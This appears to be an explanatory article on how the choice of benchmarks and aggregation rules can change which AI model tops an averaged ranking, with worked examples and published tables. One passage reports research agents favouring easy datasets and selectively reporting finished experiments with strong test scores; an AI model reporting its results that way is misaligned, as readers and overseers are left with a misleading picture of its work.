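# How the choice of benchmarks can distort averaged comparisons of AI models

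## What an averaged comparison is and how the choice of tests enters it

An averaged comparison of AI models ranks them by a single number that combines each model's scores on several tests. Developers publish these rankings when they release a model, buyers look at them before choosing one, and reporters use them to say which company is ahead. The number depends on both the model's capability and the choice of tests, so two people who average different tests can name different winners even when every score is correct.

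A benchmark is a test for comparing models, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a well-known older example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. IFEval gives a model instructions that a script can check, such as a ban on commas, and the score reflects how many it follows. On WildBench, a set of realistic conversations, other language models grade each answer from 1 to 10. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore often in different units, so anyone who averages them has to decide how to combine them.

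An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many scores into one. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) complained in *What are the best systems?* that researchers had put most of their effort into new datasets and metrics and very little into aggregation. A composite index is an averaged comparison that an organisation publishes under a name and keeps up to date. One example is HELM Capabilities, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2025) launched with 22 models and five benchmarks, one each for general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics.

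### Four aggregation rules

The plain mean is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of benchmarks, so each of n benchmarks has a weight of 1/n. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) describes it as the default in many prominent test suites.

In a weighted mean, the compiler gives each benchmark its own weight, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving a benchmark out is the same as giving it a weight of zero and sharing its weight among the rest. Choosing tests is therefore a way of weighting them, but a compiler who uses unequal weights usually has to print them, while the table doesn't show which benchmarks were left out.

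To compute a standardised mean, the compiler first rescales every benchmark to the same spread. For each benchmark, the compiler takes the scores of a field of models, subtracts the field's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. A result of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the field's average on any benchmark. The compiler then averages each model's results across the benchmarks.

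A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of rival models it beats, regardless of the margin. Its overall win rate is the average of these shares across the benchmarks. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark paper, counts a tie as half a win and proves that ranking models by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average place. With only two models, each model's overall win rate is the share of benchmarks it wins.

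These rules can produce opposite rankings. Colombo and colleagues give a toy example of three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. Scores run from 10 to 15 on one task and never exceed 5 on the other five. Adding up the scores ranks the systems A, B, C, because the task with the large scores dominates the sum. Adding up their ranks on each task gives C, B, A.

None of the four is obviously right, and HELM has changed its own method. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM first used the mean win rate because its benchmarks had different metrics, and averaging across different scales is problematic. For HELM Capabilities, Stanford CRFM rescaled the WildBench grades to run from 0 to 1 like the other scores and switched to the plain mean. It did so because a tiny change in a score can reverse two models' places and so move the win rate by a full step, and because the win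 rate depends on which other models are in the table. For example, suppose a table contains only models A and B, and A leads on one benchmark. Ten more models are then added, with scores that fall between A's and B's on that benchmark and outside the gap between them on all the others. On the first benchmark, A now beats eleven rivals and B beats none. On every other benchmark, A and B differ by only one rival out of eleven. The first benchmark therefore counts eleven times as much as any other in the comparison of A and B, though neither model has changed.

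### The lead formula

For any of these means, model A's lead over model B is

lead = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' scores on benchmark i and wᵢ is that benchmark's weight. In words: for each benchmark, take A's score minus B's, multiply by the weight, and add up the results. The formula covers the standardised mean too, since dividing scores by the spread sᵢ amounts to using a weight of 1/(n·sᵢ). It also covers the win rate, if a and b stand for the two models' win rates on each benchmark.

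Each term is a benchmark's weight multiplied by the gap between the models' scores, so the benchmark's effect on the result depends on both. In a plain mean, where all tests have the same nominal weight, a test on which the models differ by twenty points moves the lead ten times as much as one on which they differ by two. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) noted in *The Benchmark Lottery* that, as a result, simple averaging can implicitly give more weight to tests with more room left below the maximum score.

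In September 2025 Stanford CRFM published the mean scores of eleven models on five benchmarks that use very long documents. Scores on RULER HotPotQA, a question-answering test, ran from 0.35 to 0.70. Scores on a summarising test ran only from 0.110 to 0.176, partly because they measured overlap with a reference summary, which was low for every model. Each test had a fifth of the weight, so two models' means could differ by up to 0.07 because of HotPotQA but by little more than 0.01 because of the summarising test. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the best summarising score and finished eighth. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 finished first, 0.119 ahead of Scout, and the two question-answering tests from the RULER suite accounted for 73% of that lead.

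Gordienko and colleagues took 22 models' results on MMLU and treated each of its 57 subjects as a separate test. They then calculated how many subjects a model would need perfect scores on to rank first, if its developer trained it on the questions. The median model needed 16 subjects under the plain mean and 44.5 under the mean win rate. Training on the test is a different abuse from choosing the tests, and assuming perfect scores overstates its effect. But the same arithmetic applies to choosing tests, because large gaps on a minority of them can outweigh all the other results in a plain mean.

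Rescaling scores before averaging them is itself a way of weighting the tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and used to run a popular leaderboard, changed its scoring so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* illustrates the change with two models, here called X and Y, on two very hard tests. On a free-answer test, X scores 0 and Y scores 10. On a multiple-choice test with two options per question, X scores 52 and Y scores 40. X has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing alone earns about 50 on the two-option test, so rescaling turns X's 52 into 4 and Y's 40, which is below chance, into 0. Y then has the higher average, 5 to 2.

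Overlap also creates a hidden weight, because an average counts the same thing twice if two benchmarks measure it. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a suite of six benchmarks in which two, the reasoning collection BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so a plain mean gave double weight to nearly the same signal. The ranking was also sensitive to the choice of weights. Random weights, with every combination equally likely, changed the top model in 38% of trials, and weights that stayed close to equal changed it in 12%.

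### A worked example with six tests

The following scores are invented. The school-knowledge test is saturated, meaning the best models now score too close to the ceiling to be reliably told apart. The Chinese-language test represents a language-specific suite, a group of benchmarks written in one language or about its culture. The "spread" column gives the standard deviation across a larger, imagined set of models.

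| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | A − B | Spread | A − B in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science | 82 | 78 | +4 | 8 | +0.50 |
| Competition mathematics | 71 | 66 | +5 | 10 | +0.50 |
| Software repair | 64 | 61 | +3 | 6 | +0.50 |
| Long documents | 57 | 60 | −3 | 6 | −0.50 |
| School knowledge (saturated) | 97 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Chinese language | 70 | 85 | −15 | 12 | −1.25 |

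Over all six tests, A averages 73.5 and B averages 74.5, so B leads by one point. Without the Chinese test, A averages 74.2 and B averages 72.4, so A leads by 1.8 points, though no individual score has changed. Without the saturated test, B's lead grows to 1.2 points. The models tie on that test, so including it adds nothing to the gap between their total scores but increases the number of tests the gap is divided by, which shrinks any lead the other tests produce.

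| Tests in the average | A's lead, plain mean | A's lead, standardised mean | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −1.0 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Without Chinese language | +1.8 | +0.20 | 70% |
| Without school knowledge | −1.2 | −0.05 | 60% |

The Chinese test has a sixth of the weight and accounts for half of all the points by which the two models differ, 15 out of 30. Standardising cuts it down somewhat, because scores on that test vary a good deal across the field anyway, and B's advantage nearly vanishes. The win rate treats the fifteen-point defeat as one defeat and has A in front throughout. (A spread as small as the saturated test's has an awkward side effect of its own, since a single point there would count for as much as twelve points of Chinese.)

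A compiler who finds it crude to drop the Chinese test could instead give it 10% of the total weight and divide the rest equally among the other tests. A would then lead by 0.12. The winner changes at a weight of about 10.7%, and it would be hard to justify choosing 16.7% over 10% on principle.

Removing one benchmark changes the winner of a plain mean if the leader's margin on that benchmark is larger than its lead in the mean multiplied by the number of benchmarks. Here the product is 6 points, and only B's 15-point margin in Chinese exceeds it. Doing this for every benchmark in turn is the simplest form of a leave-one-out check, which recomputes a ranking once for each benchmark with that benchmark removed. Removing several benchmarks at once can change the ranking far more.

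### False scores, favourable settings and favourable selection

People who distrust published comparisons often treat three different complaints as one. The first is that a score doesn't measure what the model can do, because the developer made it up or the model had seen the questions in training. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan considers outright fraud rare.

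Another complaint is that a model's score can be real but come from test conditions that its rivals did not have. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with chain of thought, a way of prompting that has the model write out intermediate steps. The rivals' scores in the same comparison came from tests without it. Chan reports that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. OpenAI's caption mentioned the chain of thought, but not that the rivals were tested without it. The software that runs a test can also vary. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the rankings that three implementations of MMLU produced for the same models.

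Favourable selection is a separate problem, and the GPT-4o announcement is a possible example. It included six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used a little earlier to present Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but had no scores to check this against. The suspicion may be unfair. If it is right, though, the announcement gave readers a lopsided picture, even if all six published figures were accurate and the settings were identical for every model.

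The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An independent tester who reruns a benchmark may catch an invented score, and one who reruns it under common settings will remove an advantage that came from the prompt. Finding out whether a model trained on the questions is harder. Only results on other benchmarks can reveal selection, because rerunning the published ones gives the same scores. In the strict sense, distortion through the choice of tests refers only to selection, where the scores are true and fairly obtained but the list of benchmarks suits one of the models.

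### Skew without intent

Choosing benchmarks because of how they make a particular model look is cherry-picking. But the lead formula doesn't depend on motive, so a list chosen in good faith can tilt an average just as far. A team building a good programming model will follow its progress on programming tests, and will naturally publish its results on those tests when the model is ready. Someone compiling a comparison who reads only English will tend to collect English benchmarks. In the invented table, either habit would be enough to leave out the Chinese column and put A ahead.

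A whole field can also adopt tests that favour some model designs over others. Dehghani and colleagues describe GLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding and that became nearly compulsory for papers on new language models. Seven of the eight tasks ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text to each other, a format that suits some designs better than others. They point out that equally plausible tasks might have encouraged different designs. Their account gives no sign that anyone meant to favour a particular design.

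Adding more tests does not reliably cancel out the accidents of selection. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims to the state of the art, accepts that they would cancel out if the tests were independent, but argues that tasks in the same suite frequently share data sources, design choices or evaluation protocols, so they tend to err in the same direction. For example, adding ten English benchmarks would not make up for a missing Chinese one, and if a Chinese benchmark were added later, it would count for less in the average.

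No list of benchmarks is neutral. All benchmarks "encode values about what is salient and important", as Dehghani and colleagues write, down to which languages count. Equal weighting is also a judgement, because it treats a point on the Chinese test as worth the same as a point on the software repair test. Whether an average is skewed therefore depends on its purpose. A publisher in Shanghai choosing between A and B should keep the Chinese test and perhaps count it double, which puts B ahead by three points. An engineering firm in Ohio has good reason to leave that test out and should buy A.

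## How many different winners can be produced by choosing a subset of tests

A developer that runs its model on ten benchmarks and publishes four of the results can turn a tie into a comfortable lead. Simple arithmetic gives the size of that lead, but finding how many models could finish first on some subset of the tests takes experiments. Researchers have counted these possible winners in several fields.

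### The best four of ten

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Their scores on any one test will still differ by a few points, because the test has a limited number of questions and one model will happen to get more of them right. Assume these differences are normally distributed (on a bell curve) around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 200-question test produces differences of about that size when both models answer half the questions correctly. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5, if the models' mistakes are independent.

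A's expected average lead over all ten tests is zero, with a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. If A's developer chooses four tests before seeing any results, the expected lead is still zero, but the standard deviation rises to 2.5 points.

Now suppose the developer looks at the results first. It lines up the ten differences from A's best to A's worst and publishes the top four. The top difference will nearly always be well above zero, for the same reason that the tallest of ten people is usually taller than average. Standard statistical tables give the expected value at each place in such a line-up. For ten draws, the first four places come out at 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.38 standard deviations above the average. (A spreadsheet gives nearly the same values. The r-th largest of n draws lies close to the point that a share (r − 0.375)/(n + 0.25) of the normal distribution exceeds.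 For the largest of ten, that share is 6.1% and the point is 1.55.)

The four values average 0.89. Multiplied by the standard deviation of 5 points, that gives A an expected lead of 4.5 points over a model that is exactly as good. The same steps give the expected lead for other numbers of published tests:

| Best results published, out of ten | Expected lead in standard deviations | Expected lead in points |
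|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Even a developer that leaves out only its two worst results gains 1.6 points. A larger pool of tests increases the gain. Choosing the best four of twenty tests gives an expected lead of 1.33 standard deviations, or 6.7 points.

B's developer can do the same with these ten results. B's best four tests are A's worst four, so B's announcement would show B ahead by 4.5 points. The two announcements would have no test in common, and the gaps they report between the models would differ by nine points.

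Selecting tests can also make a worse model look better. If A is truly 3 points worse than B on every test, with the same noise, A still comes out about 1.5 points ahead on its best four results.

The calculation assumes that the differences on the ten tests are independent. If they are correlated, part of each difference is common to all the tests, and choosing among the tests can't change that part. With a correlation of ρ between any two tests, the expected lead from selection is 0.89 × 5 × √(1 − ρ), or 3.2 points when ρ is 0.5. But real models also have strengths and weaknesses, which make the differences vary more from test to test than luck alone would, and so give a developer more to choose from.

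### Counting the possible winners

A real leaderboard has dozens of models of unequal quality. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues studied how the choice of tasks affects the rankings on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. They took the scores of 55 models, many of them variants of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. For every possible combination of the eight tasks, they averaged each model's scores and ranked the models again.

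The 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight produced six different winners. The order just below first place was much less stable. Nearly 60 choices gave a different top three, counting a change of order as a difference, and the same was true of the top five.

Among ten of the model designs, a model's rank could change substantially with the choice of tasks. Across all eight tasks, the Switch Transformer came first and the Universal Transformer fifth. The Universal Transformer came first when the ranking used only a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A third design, Adaptive Softmax, came first when the average covered only BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and CB, a small test of inference.

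Dehghani and colleagues ran 32 image models on the 19 tasks of a computer-vision suite and found 12 different winners on single tasks. The 171 possible pairs of tasks gave 20 different winners. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the model BigBird had the best average over five tasks, although it won none of them and reached the top three on only one. BigBird would fail a leave-one-out check, because removing the path-finding task from the average produces a different winner, and removing the list-processing task instead produces another.

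These counts don't measure margins of victory. A model that wins by a tenth of a point counts the same as one that wins by five, so some of the six SuperGLUE winners may have been practically tied. Selection also has limits, since 49 of the 55 models could not finish first on any choice of four tasks. In the closer comparison, three of the ten designs did not reach the top five on any of the listed combinations. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that suites of this kind are fairly good at filtering out designs that do badly on most tasks.

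In forecasting, the choice of tests had more scope to change the winner. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen methods for predicting the next values in a series, such as monthly tourist numbers or daily road traffic. Seven of the methods were classical statistical ones and six used deep learning. The researchers first ranked the methods by percentage error across thirteen datasets that papers in the field commonly report. They then repeated the ranking on smaller groups of those datasets, looking for groups that would put a given method first or in the top three.

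Papers that introduce new forecasting methods typically use between three and six datasets. With four datasets, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could appear best and ten (77%) could appear in the top three, depending on which four were chosen. With three datasets, seven methods (about 54%) could appear best and twelve (about 92%) could appear in the top three. With six datasets, ten methods (77%) could still appear in the top three.

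The deep-learning methods benefited most. Two of them, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. An author who chose datasets selectively could still have presented Informer as the best method on up to five datasets, and TCN on up to six. ETS, a much older statistical method, shared the best median rank with the deep-learning method NHITS and was steadier across datasets.

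Choosing four tests produced six possible winners in both studies, but one compared 55 models and the other thirteen methods. A count of winners therefore means little without the size of the field, the number of tests available and how much the tests differ. The forecasting percentages are also an upper limit, since they show what a determined author could do, not how often authors do it. Evidence about AI developers' actual habits has to come from the results they publish. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for any selection of a few unrepresentative datasets, even a random one, which is broader than the usual sense.

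Choosing which datasets to report can make even a bad method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series, demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. Tests on the whole collection confirm that this is a poor idea, but the truncated version beats the ordinary one on all of twenty hand-picked datasets. A reader who sees only those twenty can't tell whether the researchers picked them before or after computing the results.

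### Changes of mix that favour nobody in particular

Rankings also change when nobody is trying to promote a model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) studied this with BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A language model labelled each question by subject, the skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture. Users can then draw a test with a chosen mix of subjects from the collection.

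The experiment used fifteen open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 questions in English and in Korean. It chose the questions in four ways, with 100 simulations. One way was purely random, and another balanced the subjects. The other two copied the mix of subjects in MixEval, a benchmark designed to resemble real users' questions, and in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. All four are reasonable ways to build a general test, but their mixes of subjects differ widely. Humanities and social science questions make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena and more than half of MixEval.

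On average, a model's accuracy was 3.39 percentage points higher on its best mix than on its worst in English, and 4.95 points higher in Korean. The largest differences for any one model were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. These figures don't show how much one model's lead over another would change, because a mix that is easier for every model can raise all the scores together and leave the gaps the same.

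Ranks are more informative here, because they change only when models move relative to each other. For each model, the researchers compared its ranks under one way of drawing the questions with its ranks under another. Fifteen models and six pairs of methods make 90 comparisons per language. The distribution of ranks differed significantly in 48 of these comparisons in English (53.3%) and 49 in Korean (54.4%), using a strict threshold of p < 0.01 and a correction for running many tests at once. With so many simulated tests, however, even a small shift in a model's typical rank can be significant, so these percentages don't show how large the shifts were.

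*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also notes that a leaderboard can keep its overall structure while individual models change places. In its English accuracy results, only two of the fifteen models came first in any of the six broad subject areas, and both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Korean also had only two winners, both from that family. Lower down, a smaller Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters ranked fourth in science and twelfth in art and sport. In English, 29.5% of all model pairs swapped order between those two subjects.

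Such changes may simply reflect buyers' different needs. In one of the paper's scenarios, a test for an English legal chatbot combined law questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers. The two leading Qwen3 models swapped places on that test compared with a general test that balanced the subjects.

Unlike the studies of SuperGLUE and forecasting, BenchHub varied the mix of individual questions drawn from a common pool. A developer usually includes or leaves out a whole benchmark, which can also remove a format, a scoring rule or a language. The BenchHub figures therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of including or leaving out whole benchmarks.

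Some research agents, which are programs that use language models to plan, run and write up experiments, now choose tests themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select datasets. They worried that an agent would choose familiar benchmarks for their popularity, so they invented a task in which a model had to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles".

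Luo and colleagues built twenty datasets for this task, each harder than the one before. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled their order in every run. The agents had to choose four on which to evaluate their own method. They could see each dataset's name and an invented score presented as the best from earlier work, which was lower for harder datasets. Each agent completed 1,000 runs with these scores, then 1,000 without them.

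Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 runs and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of them. Without the earlier scores, the figure was 79.6%. Because the order was random, this favoured neither easy nor hard datasets in the experiment. In practice, lists have a fixed order, so whoever wrote the list would in effect be choosing the tests.

The AI Scientist v2 favored easy datasets when it could see the scores. It then made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels and only 9.0% from the second hardest. When it could not see the scores, its choices were spread about evenly, with 18.0% from the easiest level. Favoring easy datasets makes a method's absolute results look better, but it doesn't necessarily increase the method's lead over earlier methods, which also score highly on those datasets.

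Neither agent was cherry-picking in the sense of the ten-test calculation. Luo and colleagues stopped the runs before the agents had tried out their methods, so the agents had no results of their own to choose by. In a separate experiment, however, the agents did use results to choose which of several finished experiments to report. They favoured those with strong test scores, even if the training and validation scores were weak.

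Readers of the finished papers would have had trouble noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw, including poorly chosen benchmarks and selective reporting. Given only the final paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it was also given the agents' logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

### Ranking by places instead of points

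Colombo and colleagues propose changing how test results are combined. Their method, known as the Borda count, adds up each model's ranks on the individual tests and orders the models by the total, which is equivalent to ranking them by average win rate. They chose it as a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that contradicts the individual tests on as few pairs of models as possible. The exact consensus can take impractically long to compute when there are many models.

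To test how stable the Borda count's rankings are, they used public results from three suites, including GLUE, which had 105 systems and nine tasks. They picked tasks at random, ranked the systems on those tasks alone and measured how well the result agreed with the ranking on the full suite. They repeated this 100 times for each number of tasks, using both the Borda count and the plain mean. The Borda rankings agreed better with their full-suite version, and the advantage was clearest when between a quarter and three quarters of the tasks remained.

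Under a rank-based method, a test can move a model only as many places as there are rivals, however large the difference in points. Colombo and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with twenty systems and twenty tasks, where they replaced the scores on some tasks with scores that tended to reverse the correct order of the systems. Under the plain mean, more than three quarters of all pairs were in the wrong order once two to five tasks were corrupted, depending on how far apart the systems were. The most robust rank-based method, which ranks the systems on each question and then combines those rankings, reached that level of error only when ten or eleven tasks were corrupted.

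This is good evidence that using ranks protects a table against one strange test, but weaker evidence that it produces the right order. Colombo and colleagues compared each rule's results on a few tasks with its results on all of them, and a rule that listed the models alphabetically would pass that check perfectly. The plain mean and the Borda count also disagree on the full suites. On XTREME, a suite of tasks in many languages, the third-best system by the plain mean was only sixth by the Borda count. A stability test can't show which order is better, because that depends on a judgment about whether large margins should matter.

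Using ranks doesn't prevent deliberate selection either. Colombo and colleagues dropped tasks at random, but a developer can choose to drop the ones its model lost. In the example with ten tests and two equally good models, A wins at least four tests in 83% of cases, and its developer can then publish a table with four wins out of four. A's average win rate on its best four tests would be 94%, although its true win rate is 50%. If the four tests were named in advance, A would have only a one in sixteen chance of winning them all.

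Like the win rate, the Borda count depends on which other models are in the table. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites an observation by Hardt that adding weak models can reorder leaderboards that combine many tasks. Someone who compiles a comparison from ranks can therefore influence the result by choosing which models to include, as well as which tests.

### Small selections that keep the order

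A short list of tests can still be a good one. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for small sets of datasets that would reproduce the ranking from a much larger collection. Their methods chose datasets by their characteristics, without using the scores of the models being compared. One method, farthest-first selection, starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen, so that a few datasets cover as wide a range as possible.

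The time series classification results covered 35 methods on 112 datasets. The best strategy for choosing datasets needed only five to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the same field, twenty hand-picked datasets had made discarding a quarter of the data seem like a good idea. The difference came from how the datasets were picked, since the smaller selection was far more faithful to the full set.

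The method works better for some kinds of models than for others. Gusev and Zaytsev also tried it on 57 language tasks and 31 models that convert text into numbers for purposes such as search. Among the selection methods that reached a correlation of 0.90, the typical one needed five or six tasks to reach it on average and twelve to reach it reliably. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, the typical one needed fifteen datasets to reach it on average, and no method reached it reliably with twenty or fewer. Careful selection preserved the order of those systems no better than random selection did.

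A subset of tasks can produce a ranking that correlates highly with the full ranking but still changes which model comes first. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection preserved the overall order of 31 models better than random draws did, but it did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which usually reflects how close to first place the true leader comes. Summed over selections of two to twenty tasks, the better version of farthest-first selection scored 8.6 out of a possible 18, while random draws scored 11.5.

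## Chinese-language tests in the results tables of Chinese and Western models

In the invented table of six tests, a single Chinese benchmark determined which model came first. Published tables contain similar cases. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tests its models in English and Chinese, while the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis is almost entirely in English. Skill in Chinese can therefore raise a model's rank in one average and have little or no effect on its rank in another.

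### What the tests contain

Early Chinese suites tested language skills. *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) combines nine tasks, such as classifying sentences and answering questions about a passage, all using text originally written in Chinese. In 2023 several groups moved on to exam questions in the style of MMLU, and two of the resulting suites, C-Eval and CMMLU, still appear in developers' tables.

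C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional qualifications. Huang, Bai and colleagues (*C-EVAL*, 2023) took most of the questions from mock exams, because models may have seen the real national exams in training, and they keep the answers to the main test set private. About a third of the questions are on science, engineering and mathematics, where the right answer is the same in every country. Other subjects are specific to China, such as Mao Zedong Thought, modern Chinese history and the civil service exam.

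*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has 11,528 questions in 67 subjects. It classes 16 of the subjects, including Chinese driving rules and Chinese food culture, as China-specific, meaning that they don't exist elsewhere or that their answers may differ there. The suite also covers ancient Chinese, which is nearly impossible to test in translation.

### Why Chinese training text helps

Li and colleagues suggest that models do worse on China-specific subjects because the information is either missing from their training text or inconsistent across languages. For example, few English web pages explain how to qualify as a teacher in China, and the rules of the road would differ between texts in different languages.

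The early results fit this explanation. GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University trained on English and Chinese, scored 7.0 points lower than OpenAI's ChatGPT on C-Eval as a whole. Huang and colleagues found that the gap was only 1.1 points in the humanities and 2.2 in social science, but 12.3 in science and mathematics. On CMMLU, GPT-4 beat the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B by 17 points in science and mathematics and by less than 3 in the China-specific subjects. Baichuan2 scored higher than GPT-4 in only eight of the 67 subjects. Six of those were China-specific, and the other two, arts and philosophy, contained a lot of Chinese material.

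Those models differed in much more than their share of Chinese text. A cleaner test is to train one model further on Chinese, which produces small gains or none. Meta's LLaMA-13B scored 31.2% on CMMLU, where guessing earns 25%, and two versions with added Chinese training scored 31.9% and 32.6%. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) describes the same experiment with Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. After further training on Chinese text, it scored 49.1% on C-Eval, slightly below the original's 50.3%. Only the version also trained to follow instructions scored higher than its original counterpart, by 51.5% to 50.7%. Adding Chinese text late in training evidently does little for exam scores. The models with large advantages are those whose developers used plenty of Chinese from the start, although those developers also made many other choices that could have helped.

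### DeepSeek's table of December 2024

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares four base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants: DeepSeek-V3, its predecessor DeepSeek-V2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All four are long out of date, but the results table is unusually useful here because DeepSeek ran every test itself under the same settings, reported a score for every model on every test, and marked which tests were in Chinese.

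The table has 32 tests. One measures how well a model predicts text, in units where lower is better, so it can't be averaged with the others. The other 31 have percentage scores, and DeepSeek put six of them under the heading "Chinese". DeepSeek printed no averages, so the means below are a reader's calculation from the table's rows.

| Base model | Mean of all 31 tests | Without the six tests headed "Chinese" | Also without CMath and AGIEval |
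|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.23 | 75.43 | 74.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.12 | 70.58 | 69.75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.98 | 70.72 | 70.87 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69.75 | 66.68 | 66.56 |

DeepSeek-V3 comes first in every column, so its developer had no need of the Chinese tests to win. Second place does depend on them. Qwen leads Llama by 1.14 points over all 31 tests, and Llama leads Qwen by 0.14 without the six Chinese ones. A lead that small is really a tie. (DeepSeek itself treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as level.)

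The last column also leaves out two tests that are wholly or partly in Chinese but appear under other headings. CMath, a set of Chinese mathematics problems, is listed with the mathematics tests, and AGIEval, which draws on standardised exams in both languages, is listed with the English tests. Without them, Llama leads by 1.12 points, almost exactly as much as Qwen led by at the start. Anyone who wants to take a language out of an average has to check what each test contains, because the headings don't show every test that uses it.

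Removing the six Chinese tests affects Chinese models differently. DeepSeek-V3's lead over Qwen grows from 4.1 points to 4.8, because the two models score almost the same in Chinese. DeepSeek-V2 loses the most, falling from 2.2 points behind Llama to 4.0 behind.

The six tests also don't all favour Qwen over Llama:

| Test | What it covers | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
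| C-Eval | School, university and professional exams | 89.2 | 72.5 | +16.7 |
| CMMLU | Exams and everyday knowledge | 89.5 | 73.7 | +15.8 |
| CCPM | Classical poetry | 88.5 | 78.6 | +9.9 |
| CMRC | Reading comprehension | 75.8 | 76.0 | −0.2 |
| CLUEWSC | What a pronoun refers to | 82.5 | 83.0 | −0.5 |
| C3 | Reading comprehension | 76.7 | 79.7 | −3.0 |

Llama matches or beats Qwen on Chinese-language tests where the answer is in the passage, but falls far behind on those that require knowledge the test doesn't supply. Chinese-language tests therefore measure two quite different things, reading comprehension and knowledge. A Chinese category containing only the three comprehension tests would slightly favour Llama, the American model.

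A leave-one-out check would not detect this. Qwen's average lead of 1.14 points over 31 tests amounts to 35.3 points in total, and its largest margin on any single test is 16.7 points, on C-Eval. Removing any one test therefore can't change the order, but removing the six Chinese-language tests together does. Tests that share a language tend to favour the same model, so it makes sense to remove them as a group too.

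The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Under a win rate with only these two models, Llama leads narrowly, at about 52%, with or without the Chinese tests, because each model wins three of the six Chinese tests. If a compiler averages the tests within each of DeepSeek's five headings and then averages the headings, Qwen leads by 2.3 points with the Chinese heading and 1.3 without it. Removing the Chinese tests therefore changes the order under the plain mean but not under either of these rules, so the change does not show that Qwen owed its whole standing to Chinese.

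### The same calculation for 2026

DeepSeek tests finished assistants on a different, shorter list of benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the company's strongest model as of June that year with five rivals on 22 benchmarks, of which only Chinese-SimpleQA is in Chinese. It asks short factual questions and appears in the table next to SimpleQA-Verified, an English test of the same type.

Fifteen of the benchmarks have percentage scores for all six models. DeepSeek again printed no average, so these means too are a reader's calculation.

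| Model | SimpleQA-Verified (English) | Chinese-SimpleQA | Mean of 15 tests | Mean without Chinese-SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 75.6 | 85.9 | 73.01 | 72.09 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 45.3 | 76.8 | 70.20 | 69.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9 | 84.4 | 70.09 | 69.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 46.2 | 76.4 | 67.69 | 67.07 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 36.9 | 75.9 | 65.61 | 64.87 |
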